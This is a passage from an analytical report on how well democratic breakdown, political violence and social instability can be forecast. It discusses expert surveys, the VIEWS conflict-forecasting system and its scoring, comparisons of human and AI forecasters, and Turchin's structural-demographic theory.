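A record without failures still allows for some risk, however. If n country-years pass without a breakdown, the highest annual risk p reasonably compatible with that record (at the 95 percent level) satisfies

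(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even after 1,000 country-years without a breakdown in a rich democracy, the annual risk could be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 3 percent over a decade. That calculation treats all rich democracies as equally safe, although the task force's results suggest that factional ones are at greater risk.

The income threshold has been less reliable for gradual decline. Hungary was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975, yet V-Dem classed it as an autocracy by the end of 2025. V-Dem recorded a steep fall in the United States but no breakdown, so the American case doesn't contradict the old base rate. It does show how little we can learn from the base rate, since a country can lose more than a quarter of its score on the Liberal Democracy Index without being counted as a breakdown.

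### What experts saw, and when

Since 2017, the monitoring group Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The ratings below come from the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which covers its July 2026 survey of 568 experts.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| October 2020, the low of Trump's first term | 61 |
| November 2021, the low under Biden | 66 |
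| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The November 2024 rating did not predict the 12-point fall three months later, but the experts recorded that fall in February 2025, about thirteen months before V-Dem published its scores for 2025. The surveys were therefore a fast measure of current conditions. They also recorded a partial recovery within Trump's second term, although the July rating was still closer to those for Poland (63) and Mexico (60) than to those for the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88).

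Regular surveys also avoid relying on people's memories, which can be inaccurate. In 2024, Democrats in the general public gave American democracy an average rating of 62, but when they looked back in July 2026, their average rating for 2024 was 52. A researcher who relied on those memories would miss most of the decline that Democrats reported as it happened.

Experts have been less reliable when asked about the future. In September 2025, they expected American democracy to decline further by 2027, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). Their ratings then rose by six points over the next ten months. They could still prove right about 2027, but Bright Line Watch has found that experts tend to overestimate the probability of harmful events. The group now publishes forecasts adjusted for how often such events have happened.

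Much also depends on the 2028 presidential election. The experts expect a rating of 49 in 2032 if a Republican with Trump's endorsement wins, 67 if a Republican without it wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins. A forecaster could not use slow-moving measures of wealth or institutions to determine which of these outcomes to prepare for.

### Forecasts of specific events

In December 2025, Bright Line Watch launched 39 questions on Metaculus, an online platform where people compete to make accurate forecasts. Each question describes a specific threat to democracy, such as a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt, and has separate forecasts for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events the group was tracking for the first period had happened, four of them before the launch.

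The forecasters ranked the risks fairly well. The five events they rated most likely all happened, but so did two to which they gave only 13 and 7 percent. The 7 percent forecast was for a senior military leader entering politics. The human forecasters had overlooked that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty.

Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, took her candidacy into account and put the probability at 99 percent or more. But AI systems also made the opposite mistake of counting an event without sufficient evidence. Preseen gave a 98 percent chance that a state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the Metaculus forecasters gave 3 percent, and Bright Line Watch did not consider the existing evidence sufficient. Many of the disagreements between human and AI forecasters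 were about whether past events met the definitions, while their expectations about the future were fairly similar. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, a period in which no event could yet have happened.

Timing was difficult here too. In August 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opposition figure by the end of the year at 45 percent. If the daily risk λ is constant, the chance of at least one such event in t days is

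P = 1 − e^(−λt)

A 45 percent chance over the remaining 142 days would then imply a chance of about 95 percent over two years. The forecasters gave 53 percent for 2027–2028. They may have expected most of the danger to come before the end of 2026, or thought that something already announced would count. Readers cannot tell from a single probability which explanation is right, although the two would call for quite different preparations.

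### Is the decline overstated?

Optimists' best evidence so far is the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. McFaul (2026) argued in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* that after the elections, any further attempts by Trump to undermine democratic institutions would fail. Political scientists interviewed for Langfitt's *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (2026) also considered the elections a success for democracy.

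In September, the political scientist Frances Lee predicted that the 2026 midterm elections would follow normal patterns, and said that the result could prove her wrong. Afterwards, in Sides and Lee's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026), she concluded that she had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. Republicans lost about as many seats as expected from Trump's approval rating, and he accepted the results. In North Carolina, Republicans had redrawn the map to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats, but Democrats looked likely to hold 10 of them.

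Losing candidates had also conceded so far, although some very close races remained undecided. Before the election, the adjusted expert forecast gave a 14 percent chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The median AI forecast was 37 percent. If fewer than two refuse, the result will slightly favour the experts, who gave that outcome an 86 percent chance, about 1.4 times the AI systems' 63 percent.

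Lee's optimism is compatible with V-Dem's low score. V-Dem found that elections were stable in 2025 and that most of the damage was elsewhere, so a competitive election a year later is consistent with its data. The result fits less well with the views of the 41 percent of experts who, in July, described the United States as having unfair, tilted elections and weak checks on power, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, points out that attempts to manipulate the process could not have overcome such a large swing, so a close election would have been a harder test.

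Brechenmacher's main argument is about the institutions that operate between elections. Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments, and the Justice Department became heavily politicised. She cites research showing that voting out a government rarely repairs an established democracy by itself. Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*, also argues that American democracy remains in poor condition.

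Other assessments made before the vote were also negative. Schmitz reported in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026) that the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance put American democratic performance at its lowest level in the 50 years the institute has measured. For July to October, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one area of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern.

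After the midterms, the claim that American elections had stopped working looks overstated. The midterms are much weaker evidence against the claim that checks on the president had weakened sharply. The latest Bright Line Watch ratings predate the vote, so they cannot show whether it changed experts' minds. In the summer, Metaculus forecasters predicted a year-end rating of 51, which would be a record low, while two AI systems predicted 56.

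Lee's forecast also succeeded under favourable conditions. The president's party has lost seats in all but two midterms since 1938, so she could draw on a long series of similar elections with known dates. Nobody forecasting the first serious decline of a rich, long-established democracy has a comparable record. But the number of cases is growing. Nord and colleagues identified ten countries where autocratization was newly under way in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom, and models trained on these cases may eventually do better. For now, an agency can use a ranking like V-Forecast's, if someone keeps it up to date, to decide which countries to study closely. To notice a sudden turn in an established democracy, the agency would do better to survey experts several times a year.

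## How well can political violence be forecast?

Forecasters of political violence can count deaths by month and place, while forecasters of democratic decline rely largely on expert ratings, most of them annual. Forecasters of violence therefore have more data and find out sooner when they are wrong. The best systems are good at predicting where people will die, mainly because most of those places are already violent. They are much worse at predicting the first outbreak in a peaceful country, which is the kind of forecast a stable democracy would need most.

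### How VIEWS works

The best-known public system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run. According to Uppsala University, it issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. They cover every country and, within Africa and the Middle East, a grid of squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator.

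The forecasts predict how many deaths the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) will record. UCDP bases its counts largely on news reports. The main series covers "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government. PRIO (2025) lists the inputs as past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions.

The 2020 version of ViEWS estimated only the probability that any deaths would occur. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) introduced a model that predicts how many. The team now wants forecasts to give a probability for each possible death toll, and *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why. One forecast gives a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120. Another gives a 40 percent chance of no deaths and a 60 percent chance of one. The averages are both low, at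 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, and don't show that the first forecast includes a small chance of a massacre.

### Forecasts against recorded deaths

In late 2025, PRIO published forecasts for 2026 alongside the deaths recorded from January to October 2025. The third column below extends the 2025 rate to a full year.

| | Recorded, January–October 2025 | Same rate over 12 months | VIEWS forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
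| Ukraine | 59,600 | 71,500 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 16,800 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 8,600 | 4,300 |

All three forecasts are at or below half the 2025 rate. For Palestine and Israel, this partly reflects the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025. PRIO also says that the model allows for the possibility that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine will end in 2026, and that its forecasts tend to be conservative. The forecasts are hard to use because they are averages over possible futures. For example, a 40 percent chance that the war in Ukraine continues at its 2025 rate and a 60 percent chance that it stops at once would average about 28,600 deaths, which would be badly wrong in either case. The forecasts can't be properly tested until the full count of deaths for 2026 is available.

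The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it "a clear warning bell". The war was already more than two years old, so the forecast was a warning of escalation in an existing war. Such a warning can still help an aid agency decide where to send food.

VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. PRIO calls this a strong record, but it did not report how well the previous year's list would have done as a forecast. That list might also score well, because wars tend to last.

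Which countries rank highest for conflict deaths depends heavily on how conflict is defined. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a forecasting paper that uses VIEWS as its benchmark, counts deaths by country from August 2024 to July 2025. It lists about 57,200 in Ukraine, 17,400 in Israel and Palestine, and 14,500 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Sudan, Russia and Mexico each had a little over 10,000. Congo, Russia and Mexico are all missing from VIEWS's ten highest forecasts for 2026. Mexico is missing mostly because fighting between criminal groups does not count as state-based conflict. Congo's absence is harder to explain by definition, because its government was fighting the M23 rebel movement in 2025.

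At least one other method has made smaller errors than VIEWS. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tested a method that searches the historical record for patterns of deaths similar to recent ones and bases its forecasts on what followed them. The method did best in the test period beginning in January 2022, when VIEWS's errors were typically about 38 percent larger. This comparison adds one death to every error so that errors of zero can be included.

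### Scoring a range of outcomes

VIEWS invited other researchers to compete at forecasting the full range of possible outcomes. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which predicted monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024. The teams also made retrospective forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. The organisers published the 2024–25 forecasts before the outcomes were known, so nobody could adjust a model to fit those outcomes.

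The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the number that occurred. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise, which is what F(x) would be for a perfect forecast. The CRPS adds up the squared differences between F(x) and this term across all values of x, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the size of the error.

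Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. Forecast B gives even chances of no deaths and 120. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 and B scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, A scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 and B scores 30 again. Lower scores are better, so A is better on average unless the violence occurs in more than about 36 percent of cases.

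Because 87 percent of country-months have no deaths, forecasters who put most of their probability on zero usually score well, but they score very badly when a large war begins. The organisers added two secondary measures. One depends only on the probability given to the range of deaths that includes the actual number. The other gives better scores to narrower 90 percent ranges, but adds a 20-point penalty for every death by which the actual number falls outside the range.

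### Simple benchmarks are hard to beat

A forecasting model is useful only if it beats a rule anyone could apply in a few minutes. The organisers scored several such rules on past years. The figures below are average CRPS per country-month.

| Year | Always zero | Repeat the last known month | Use the country's last 12 months | Use any country's past 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
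| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

The best rule overall treats the death tolls from a country's last 12 months as equally likely outcomes. In 2022, however, it did worse than predicting zero deaths everywhere. A rule that gave every country the same forecast did best that year, because recent history was a poor guide to where the worst violence would be.

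Forecasting by repeating the last known month did very badly in 2023. The forecasts for that year used data up to October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was extremely deadly. A peace agreement followed in November, so the rule probably predicted that the killing would continue throughout 2023 when it had already stopped. A few wars also dominate these averages. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten largest errors from always predicting zero.

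VIEWS's previous competition asked for forecasts of changes in deaths from late 2020 to early 2021. Most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that combining the entries produced a forecast significantly better than the average individual one.

At least some entries in the newer challenge did better. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that ranked first on the grid of Africa and the Middle East in the test on 2024–2025. It uses one model to estimate the chance of any deaths in a square and another to estimate how many there would be if violence occurred. If the chance is 3 percent, the forecast consists of 970 zeros and 30 draws from the second model.

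For 2018–2023, all three versions of their model almost always beat the simple rules, but only by small margins. Measured by CRPS, the main version improved on the best rule by 10 percent in 2018 and by 4 to 5 percent in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The improvement was less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022, which were by far the deadliest years and the ones when good warnings would have been most valuable.

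Mittermaier and colleagues reply that the score hides real improvements. More than 99 percent of the squares have no deaths in an average month, which makes it hard for any model to score much better than the others. In a simulation, they found that small differences in score can reflect sizeable differences in quality. Their models also clearly beat the simple rules when they compared ranks only for countries and years with some violence. Their defence is reasonable, because the yearly scores mostly measure how deadly the year was. Across the six years, the correlation between their main model's CRPS and the number of deaths was 0.99998. But the defence supports a claim about known conflict areas, where early warning is less needed.

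### Why past violence predicts future violence

Past violence is the strongest predictor in nearly all of these systems. Von der Maase (2025), in *The Currents of Conflict*, built a model that uses only the timing and location of past deaths in Africa. Over a 36-month test, only VIEWS's best combination of models beat it, and by a slight margin, despite using hundreds more variables. The simpler model was more accurate in the first three months.

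One explanation is the conflict trap, in which fighting creates conditions for more fighting. Weapons remain in circulation, former soldiers struggle to return to civilian life, investors leave, and people who profit from war obstruct peace talks. Research that von der Maase summarises found that conflict can raise the probability of further conflict in the following year by up to 20 percent, with some effect still detectable after 25 years. Violence also spreads to nearby places, often across borders.

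Another explanation is that past deaths reflect conditions nobody has measured well, such as a local breakdown of authority or a failing ceasefire. A government trying to prevent violence needs to know which explanation is right, even though a forecaster doesn't, because collecting weapons will achieve little if the deaths merely reflect an unresolved dispute.

A neural network built by the same researcher shows how much past deaths can reveal. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, treated each month's deaths as an image, with one pixel per grid square, and trained the network to predict the next images in the sequence. He tested it on 2016–2018 against a forecast of no change. For state-based conflict in Africa and the Middle East, the results were:

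| | No change | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| AUC-PR (higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.024 |

The network was much better than a no-change forecast at ranking places by risk. A no-change forecast leaves nearly every peaceful square tied at zero, so it cannot distinguish a village near a front line from one a thousand kilometres away. The network can separate the tied squares using their distance from earlier fighting. The no-change forecast would score an AUC-ROC of about 0.70 if 40 percent of the squares with later violence were already violent in the last known month and almost none of the other squares were (0.5 + 0.4/2).

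The network did not beat the no-change forecast on squared error, which compares predicted and actual amounts of violence, measured here as the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths. Predicting a little violence in many squares that stay peaceful improves the ranking but adds a small error in each of them. The difference may be negligible, since the paper gives the no-change figure to only two decimal places. When von der Maase left out the Middle East, the network did better on this measure too, by 0.004 to 0.01. The network also became less accurate over the three-year forecast, with its AUC-PR falling from about 0.6 at the start to below 0.25 by the end.

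### The first outbreak

These models have very little information to forecast from in a country with no recent violence. Most peaceful countries stay peaceful, so the best single-number forecast is close to zero even when the danger is rising. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting violence in countries without recent violence the "hard problem" of conflict prediction.

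The difficulty is easy to see in models that sort each month into states such as "peace" and "war". They usually estimate the chance of moving from peace to war as

number of moves from peace to war / number of months at peace

If a country has always been at peace, a forecast based only on its own conflict history puts its risk of conflict at zero, however tense its politics have become. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) treats such unchanging histories as a common special case. The true risk may be well above zero. By the same 3/n rule that applies to rich democracies, 400 peaceful months are compatible with a monthly risk of up to 0.75 percent, or nearly 9 percent a year.

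Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) noted in an earlier version of their article that one of the challenge's models, built from each country's own history, was by construction unable to predict an outbreak. The winning model on the grid gave every square at least a small chance of violence, but it gave more than a 99 percent chance of no deaths to a square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where a significant number of people then died.

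Mueller and Rauh address this by looking for signs of tension in newspapers. In *Reading between the lines* (2018), they used software to sort articles into topics and tracked how the mix changed within each country. Comparing a country with its own past helps with timing, because a model cannot score well just by predicting violence in countries that are usually violent. They found these changes particularly useful when risk rose in previously peaceful countries. Their team's entry in the VIEWS challenge combined 15 such topics, drawn from more than 6 million articles, with the history of conflict.

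News coverage is incomplete because editors choose which events to cover and reporters cannot reach every place. News also supplies most of the death counts that forecasters use to check their predictions, so the same gap in coverage can hide both the warning signs of violence and the violence itself.

### Violence inside democracies

VIEWS's main forecasts predict war deaths, so they provide little information about the violence that democracies usually experience. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 seriously threatened the transfer of power, but it killed too few people to matter in such a forecast.

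The nonprofit Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) records political violence and protest worldwide. Unlike UCDP, it includes events in which no one died, such as riots, assaults and peaceful protests. ACLED's Conflict Alert System forecasts the number of violent events, such as battles and attacks on civilians, up to six months ahead for countries and the regions within them. These forecasts can detect a rise in non-lethal attacks that VIEWS would miss. But the system relies mainly on ACLED's past counts, so it will probably also have difficulty predicting the first outbreak in a calm region.

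Forecasts of electoral violence are the most relevant to the health of a democracy. Election dates are also known in advance, which removes much of the timing problem. Research published in 2014 by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Susan Hyde and Ryan Jablonski suggests that governments are more likely to use violence around an election when they fear losing and when institutions do little to restrain them. Both conditions can change within months, and opinion polls can show when a government has reason to fear losing.

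The Kofi Annan Foundation publishes an index of how vulnerable upcoming elections are. Annan mediated in Kenya after the December 2007 election, when a dispute over the result led to more than 1,100 deaths. Groups of civilians or the police did much of the killing, so even a perfect forecast of state-based conflict would have missed most of it.

This kind of index can help decide where to send observers or mediators, but its accuracy is hard to measure. If mediators go to the riskiest elections and prevent violence, the warnings will look like false alarms. The fairest test would compare elections with similar ratings that did and did not receive help, although donors rarely choose at random which elections to help.

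### The sceptical case

In *Predicting armed conflict: Time to adjust our expectations?* (2017), the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann accepted that machine learning can capture complicated relationships between causes of conflict, but warned against expecting too much from it. Data on many of those causes are poor, and patterns from earlier decades may stop holding as political conditions change. The same year, Thomas Chadefaux, who also studies conflict forecasting, questioned how far conflict is systematic enough to predict.

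Much of the later evidence supports Cederman and Weidmann. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the drivers of political instability had shifted over time. Most models in VIEWS's earlier competition did worse than a forecast of no change. Von der Maase's results also suggest that the economic and political data Cederman and Weidmann worried about add little predictive power to a record of past deaths, at least for monthly forecasts of small areas.

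The sceptics' strongest claim, that conflict is mostly random, has held up less well. If it were true, von der Maase's neural network could not have ranked places as accurately as it did three years ahead, and the best entries in the newer challenge would not have beaten the simple rules in six different years. But the models' success is largely in predicting location. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model, like others, was better at predicting where people would die than when.

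It is unclear how much of the remaining error better data could remove. Some of it may be impossible to remove, because a war can depend on one commander's decision or on whether an assassin misses, and some may only look random because forecasters don't know what the main actors intend. Researchers could learn more by adding new information, such as local news or satellite images, and checking whether forecasts of first outbreaks improve, since better scores in places already at war would not answer the question.

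### Human forecasters and language models

Human forecasters can use information that no conflict dataset contains, such as a president's threat to ignore an election result. The best evidence of how well they forecast comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of geopolitical events, many of which were less than a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, found that forecasts improved when people had brief training in probability, when they worked in groups, and when the most accurate forecasters were put together. It called the top 2 percent "superforecasters".

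Language models can now do the same task at a fraction of the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by language models and people. Its questions come from prediction markets and from datasets, including ACLED's counts of violence and protest. In the results published in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to whether models or superforecasters are better now.

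In Bright Line Watch's 2026 comparison on American democracy, many of the disagreements between people and AI systems were about whether past events counted, so the comparison does not settle the question.

Researchers have to test language models on events that happen after the forecast, because a model asked in 2026 about the chance of war in Ukraine in 2022 may repeat the answer from its training data. Forecasts of first outbreaks of violence are hard to test this way, since only a few occur each year and a model may be obsolete before enough cases accumulate.

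None of these results shows whether superforecasters or language models are better than VIEWS, because the questions differ. VIEWS forecasts about 13,000 grid squares every month, far more than a panel of people could handle, while a tournament covers a few hundred questions that someone already thought worth asking. The VIEWS challenge could be used to compare them directly. People and language models would forecast the same monthly range of deaths as the statistical models in a few dozen countries, including some with no recent conflict, and all the forecasts would be scored with the CRPS. The peaceful countries would be the most informative, because people and language models could draw on political news there, while the statistical models would have almost no violence to learn from.

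## Can rising social stress be measured before a crisis?

Structural-demographic theory starts from slow economic and social changes rather than past violence. Its supporters say these changes build up before a crisis. Jack Goldstone, whose team later built the Political Instability Task Force's model, set out the theory in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had moved into history, developed the theory's equations further and in 2010 forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Protests and riots did increase, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the forecast was vague and the model used no direct data on elites.

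### Three pressures that multiply

The theory divides a society into the general population, the elites and the state. When workers outnumber jobs, wages fall behind economic growth. Ordinary people become easier to mobilise, while the rich keep more of the gains and grow in number. As a result, more wealthy or highly educated people want top positions than the society can provide, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the system. A state with heavy debts and little public trust then struggles to respond.

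Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adapted an index that Goldstone had devised for the English Civil War:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

The three components are:

mass mobilisation potential = (1/w) × urban share of the population × share aged 20–29

elite mobilisation potential = (1/ε) × (e/s)

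state fiscal distress = (public debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, list the data behind the American version.

| Term | Meaning | American data |
|---|---|---|
| w | Workers' wage divided by GDP per person | Historical wage series |
| Urban share | Proportion of people living in cities | Historical statistics |
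| Share aged 20–29 | Size of the "youth bulge" | Census Bureau |
| e | Elites as a share of the population | Simulated from w |
| ε | Average elite income divided by GDP per person | Simulated from w and e |
| s | Government jobs per person | Assumed to change little |
| Debt / GDP | National debt relative to the economy | Treasury |
| Distrust | People who trust the government only "some of the time" or "never" | Pew surveys |

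Suppose that five of these inputs each get a tenth worse. If w falls by 10 percent, mass mobilisation potential rises by 11 percent. If e rises by 10 percent and ε falls by 10 percent, elite mobilisation potential rises by 22 percent. If debt and distrust both rise by 10 percent, state fiscal distress rises by 21 percent. Together:

1.11 × 1.22 × 1.21 ≈ 1.64

The index rises by 64 percent, although no input changes by more than 10 percent. An average of the three components would rise by only 18 percent.

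Multiplying the pressures fits the theory's claim that they reinforce one another, so that hardship is less dangerous when elites are united and the state is sound. But Turchin assumes this formula rather than deriving it from data. He also tracks relative changes within one country, so no particular level of the index marks the start of danger.

The elite component is the weakest part. Turchin and Korotayev calculate it from two equations:

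de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

ε = (1 − λw)/e

In the first equation, elite numbers grow whenever relative wages are below a fixed level, w₀, and μ₀ sets the speed of growth. In the second equation, elites divide whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, and λ is the share of the population in the labour force. If s is constant, substituting the second equation into the formula makes elite mobilisation potential proportional to e²/(1 − λw). Wages therefore drive two of the three components, and a long period of low relative wages will produce a steep rise in "elite competition" whatever is happening among actual elites.

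### The 2010 forecast

In early 2010, the journal *Nature* asked scientists for forecasts for the next decade. Turchin replied that western Europe and the United States would probably become less stable. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) writes that he already had a working model, but the letter had to be very short, and he published the details in 2013.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast using a news-based archive that ran to 2018. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots, meaning violent clashes involving more than 100, but not killings. In the United States, both were low from the 1970s until 2010 and then increased about tenfold. Riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common. Britain, France, Italy and Spain also had sharp increases.

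The forecast did not specify a measure of unrest or the size of the increase, so almost any clear rise over the decade would have confirmed it. It did beat a simple trend forecast. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline.

Other simple rules would have predicted the rise in unrest just as well. Unrest was so low by 2010 that a forecaster who expected it to return towards its average would have predicted a rise, as would one who relied on a 50-year cycle. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) found peaks of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which would put the next around 2020. A summary from the time, the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, presents the letter as an argument about that cycle. The economist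 Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the pattern mildly raised his expectation of instability, and noted that a longer cycle in Turchin's data pointed to the decades around 2040. Three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle, especially as the peak expected around 1820 never came.

The evidence that unrest increased has gaps too. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a separate database of American violence and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, before the increase. The five countries' earlier peaks came at different times, yet their unrest rose together after 2010. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis, social media or a change in news coverage, would explain this more easily than five separate build-ups of pressure. Only the United States and Britain had full models, and the British one, in Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues' *Modeling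 Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, appeared in 2017, when most of the decade had passed. Peaceful demonstrations are also a normal part of democratic politics, so a rise in them is weak evidence that a democracy is in danger.

### A forecast with numbers

Turchin later made a prediction that was much easier to refute. In January 2017, his *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* set thresholds for the United States of 100 deadly events and 5 deaths per million people over five years. He wrote that if violence did not exceed them by 2025, the theory "is wrong".

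Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reports that the latest five-year count "just exceeded 100 events" and treats this as support for the theory, but he does not mention the threshold for deaths. The 100 most recent events in the database he used, Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, run from October 2020 to July 2025 and killed 353 people, or about 1 per million. The threshold required about 1,700 deaths, so the prediction failed by the rule he set in 2017.

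He had warned that the death count was an unstable measure, because a single bombing can dominate it, and that modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. Both cautions are reasonable, but the shortfall is nearly fivefold.

The result for events is fragile. The database appears to list one attack in Jacksonville, Florida, twice, under consecutive dates, although its compilers say that recent years are incomplete. How the database defines an event matters more. Of the 100 events, only five are riots and 86 are "terrorism", a category that covers one or a few people trying to kill many members of a social group, which can be a school or a workplace. The deadliest is the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

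Lone attackers provide little support for Turchin's theory, which is about mobilised masses and rival elites. Turchin calls their dominance an interesting new observation. Clionadh Raleigh, who leads ACLED, told ASIS International that the people behind such attacks are often not "even coherently political". The Cato Institute counted only 79 murders in politically motivated terrorist attacks between 2020 and 10 September 2025. Assassinations are better evidence for the theory. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) reports seven in Turchin's database for 2020–2024, more than at the peak in the 1960s.

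### What critics and defenders say

*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023), the main independent test, replaced the simulated elite figures with real ones, using the share of households earning over $150,000 for elite numbers and the top fifth's share of national income for elite income. Elite incomes in the model peak around 1987 and then fall steeply, but in the real data they rise throughout. This offsets the growth in elite numbers, so the index stays flat and misses the unrest after 2010. A shorter version based on the number of law students and law graduates' pay was also mostly flat.

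Georgescu also found that relative wages, debt, distrust and the share of people in their twenties together explained only about 18 percent of the variation in American demonstrations. She disputes the theory's account of wages, citing research in which automation accounted for 63 percent of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for about 11 percent.

Her two measures of elites are debatable because they cover different groups, and a household earning $150,000 is not necessarily competing for power. Turchin's *Age of Discord II* describes alternatives that seem closer to the theory: the size of the largest fortunes, the cost of elite education, and polarisation in Congress. Her test still shows that the steep rise depends on how the model represents elites, but it doesn't prove that stress was flat.

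Turchin and Korotayev, who defend the theory, list about twenty crises that researchers have studied with it, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They accept that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he used the same data to build the theory, but say that most later tests brought in new data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, are less convinced. Of the 35 works they found on the theory, only two set out to test it: Georgescu's, and Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own model. Most studies that applied the theory to particular countries reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a poor one.

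Recent applications of the theory have had mixed results. *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) found that the theory fitted Chile's 2019 uprising, but did so after the event. *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) used direct data on elites and, according to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, questioned the formula's elite component. Hoyer and colleagues (2025) studied societies that came under severe pressure and then reformed in time. Such cases are encouraging for governments, but they make the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can credit good reforms when a crisis doesn't happen. Turchin's team plans to publish forecasts for twelve more countries, which would be a much better test if the team specifies the measures and thresholds in advance.

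### Slower recovery from shocks

Another approach requires no theory of what causes unrest. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, like a marble in a bowl that is gradually flattening. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains why this "critical slowing down" should be visible in data. In a simple model, each period's distance from normal, x, is a fraction α of the previous one plus a new shock:

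x(t+1) = α × x(t) + shock

Here α is the lag-1 autocorrelation, or the correlation between one value and the next. The variance, which measures how widely x fluctuates, is

variance of x = variance of the shocks / (1 − α²)

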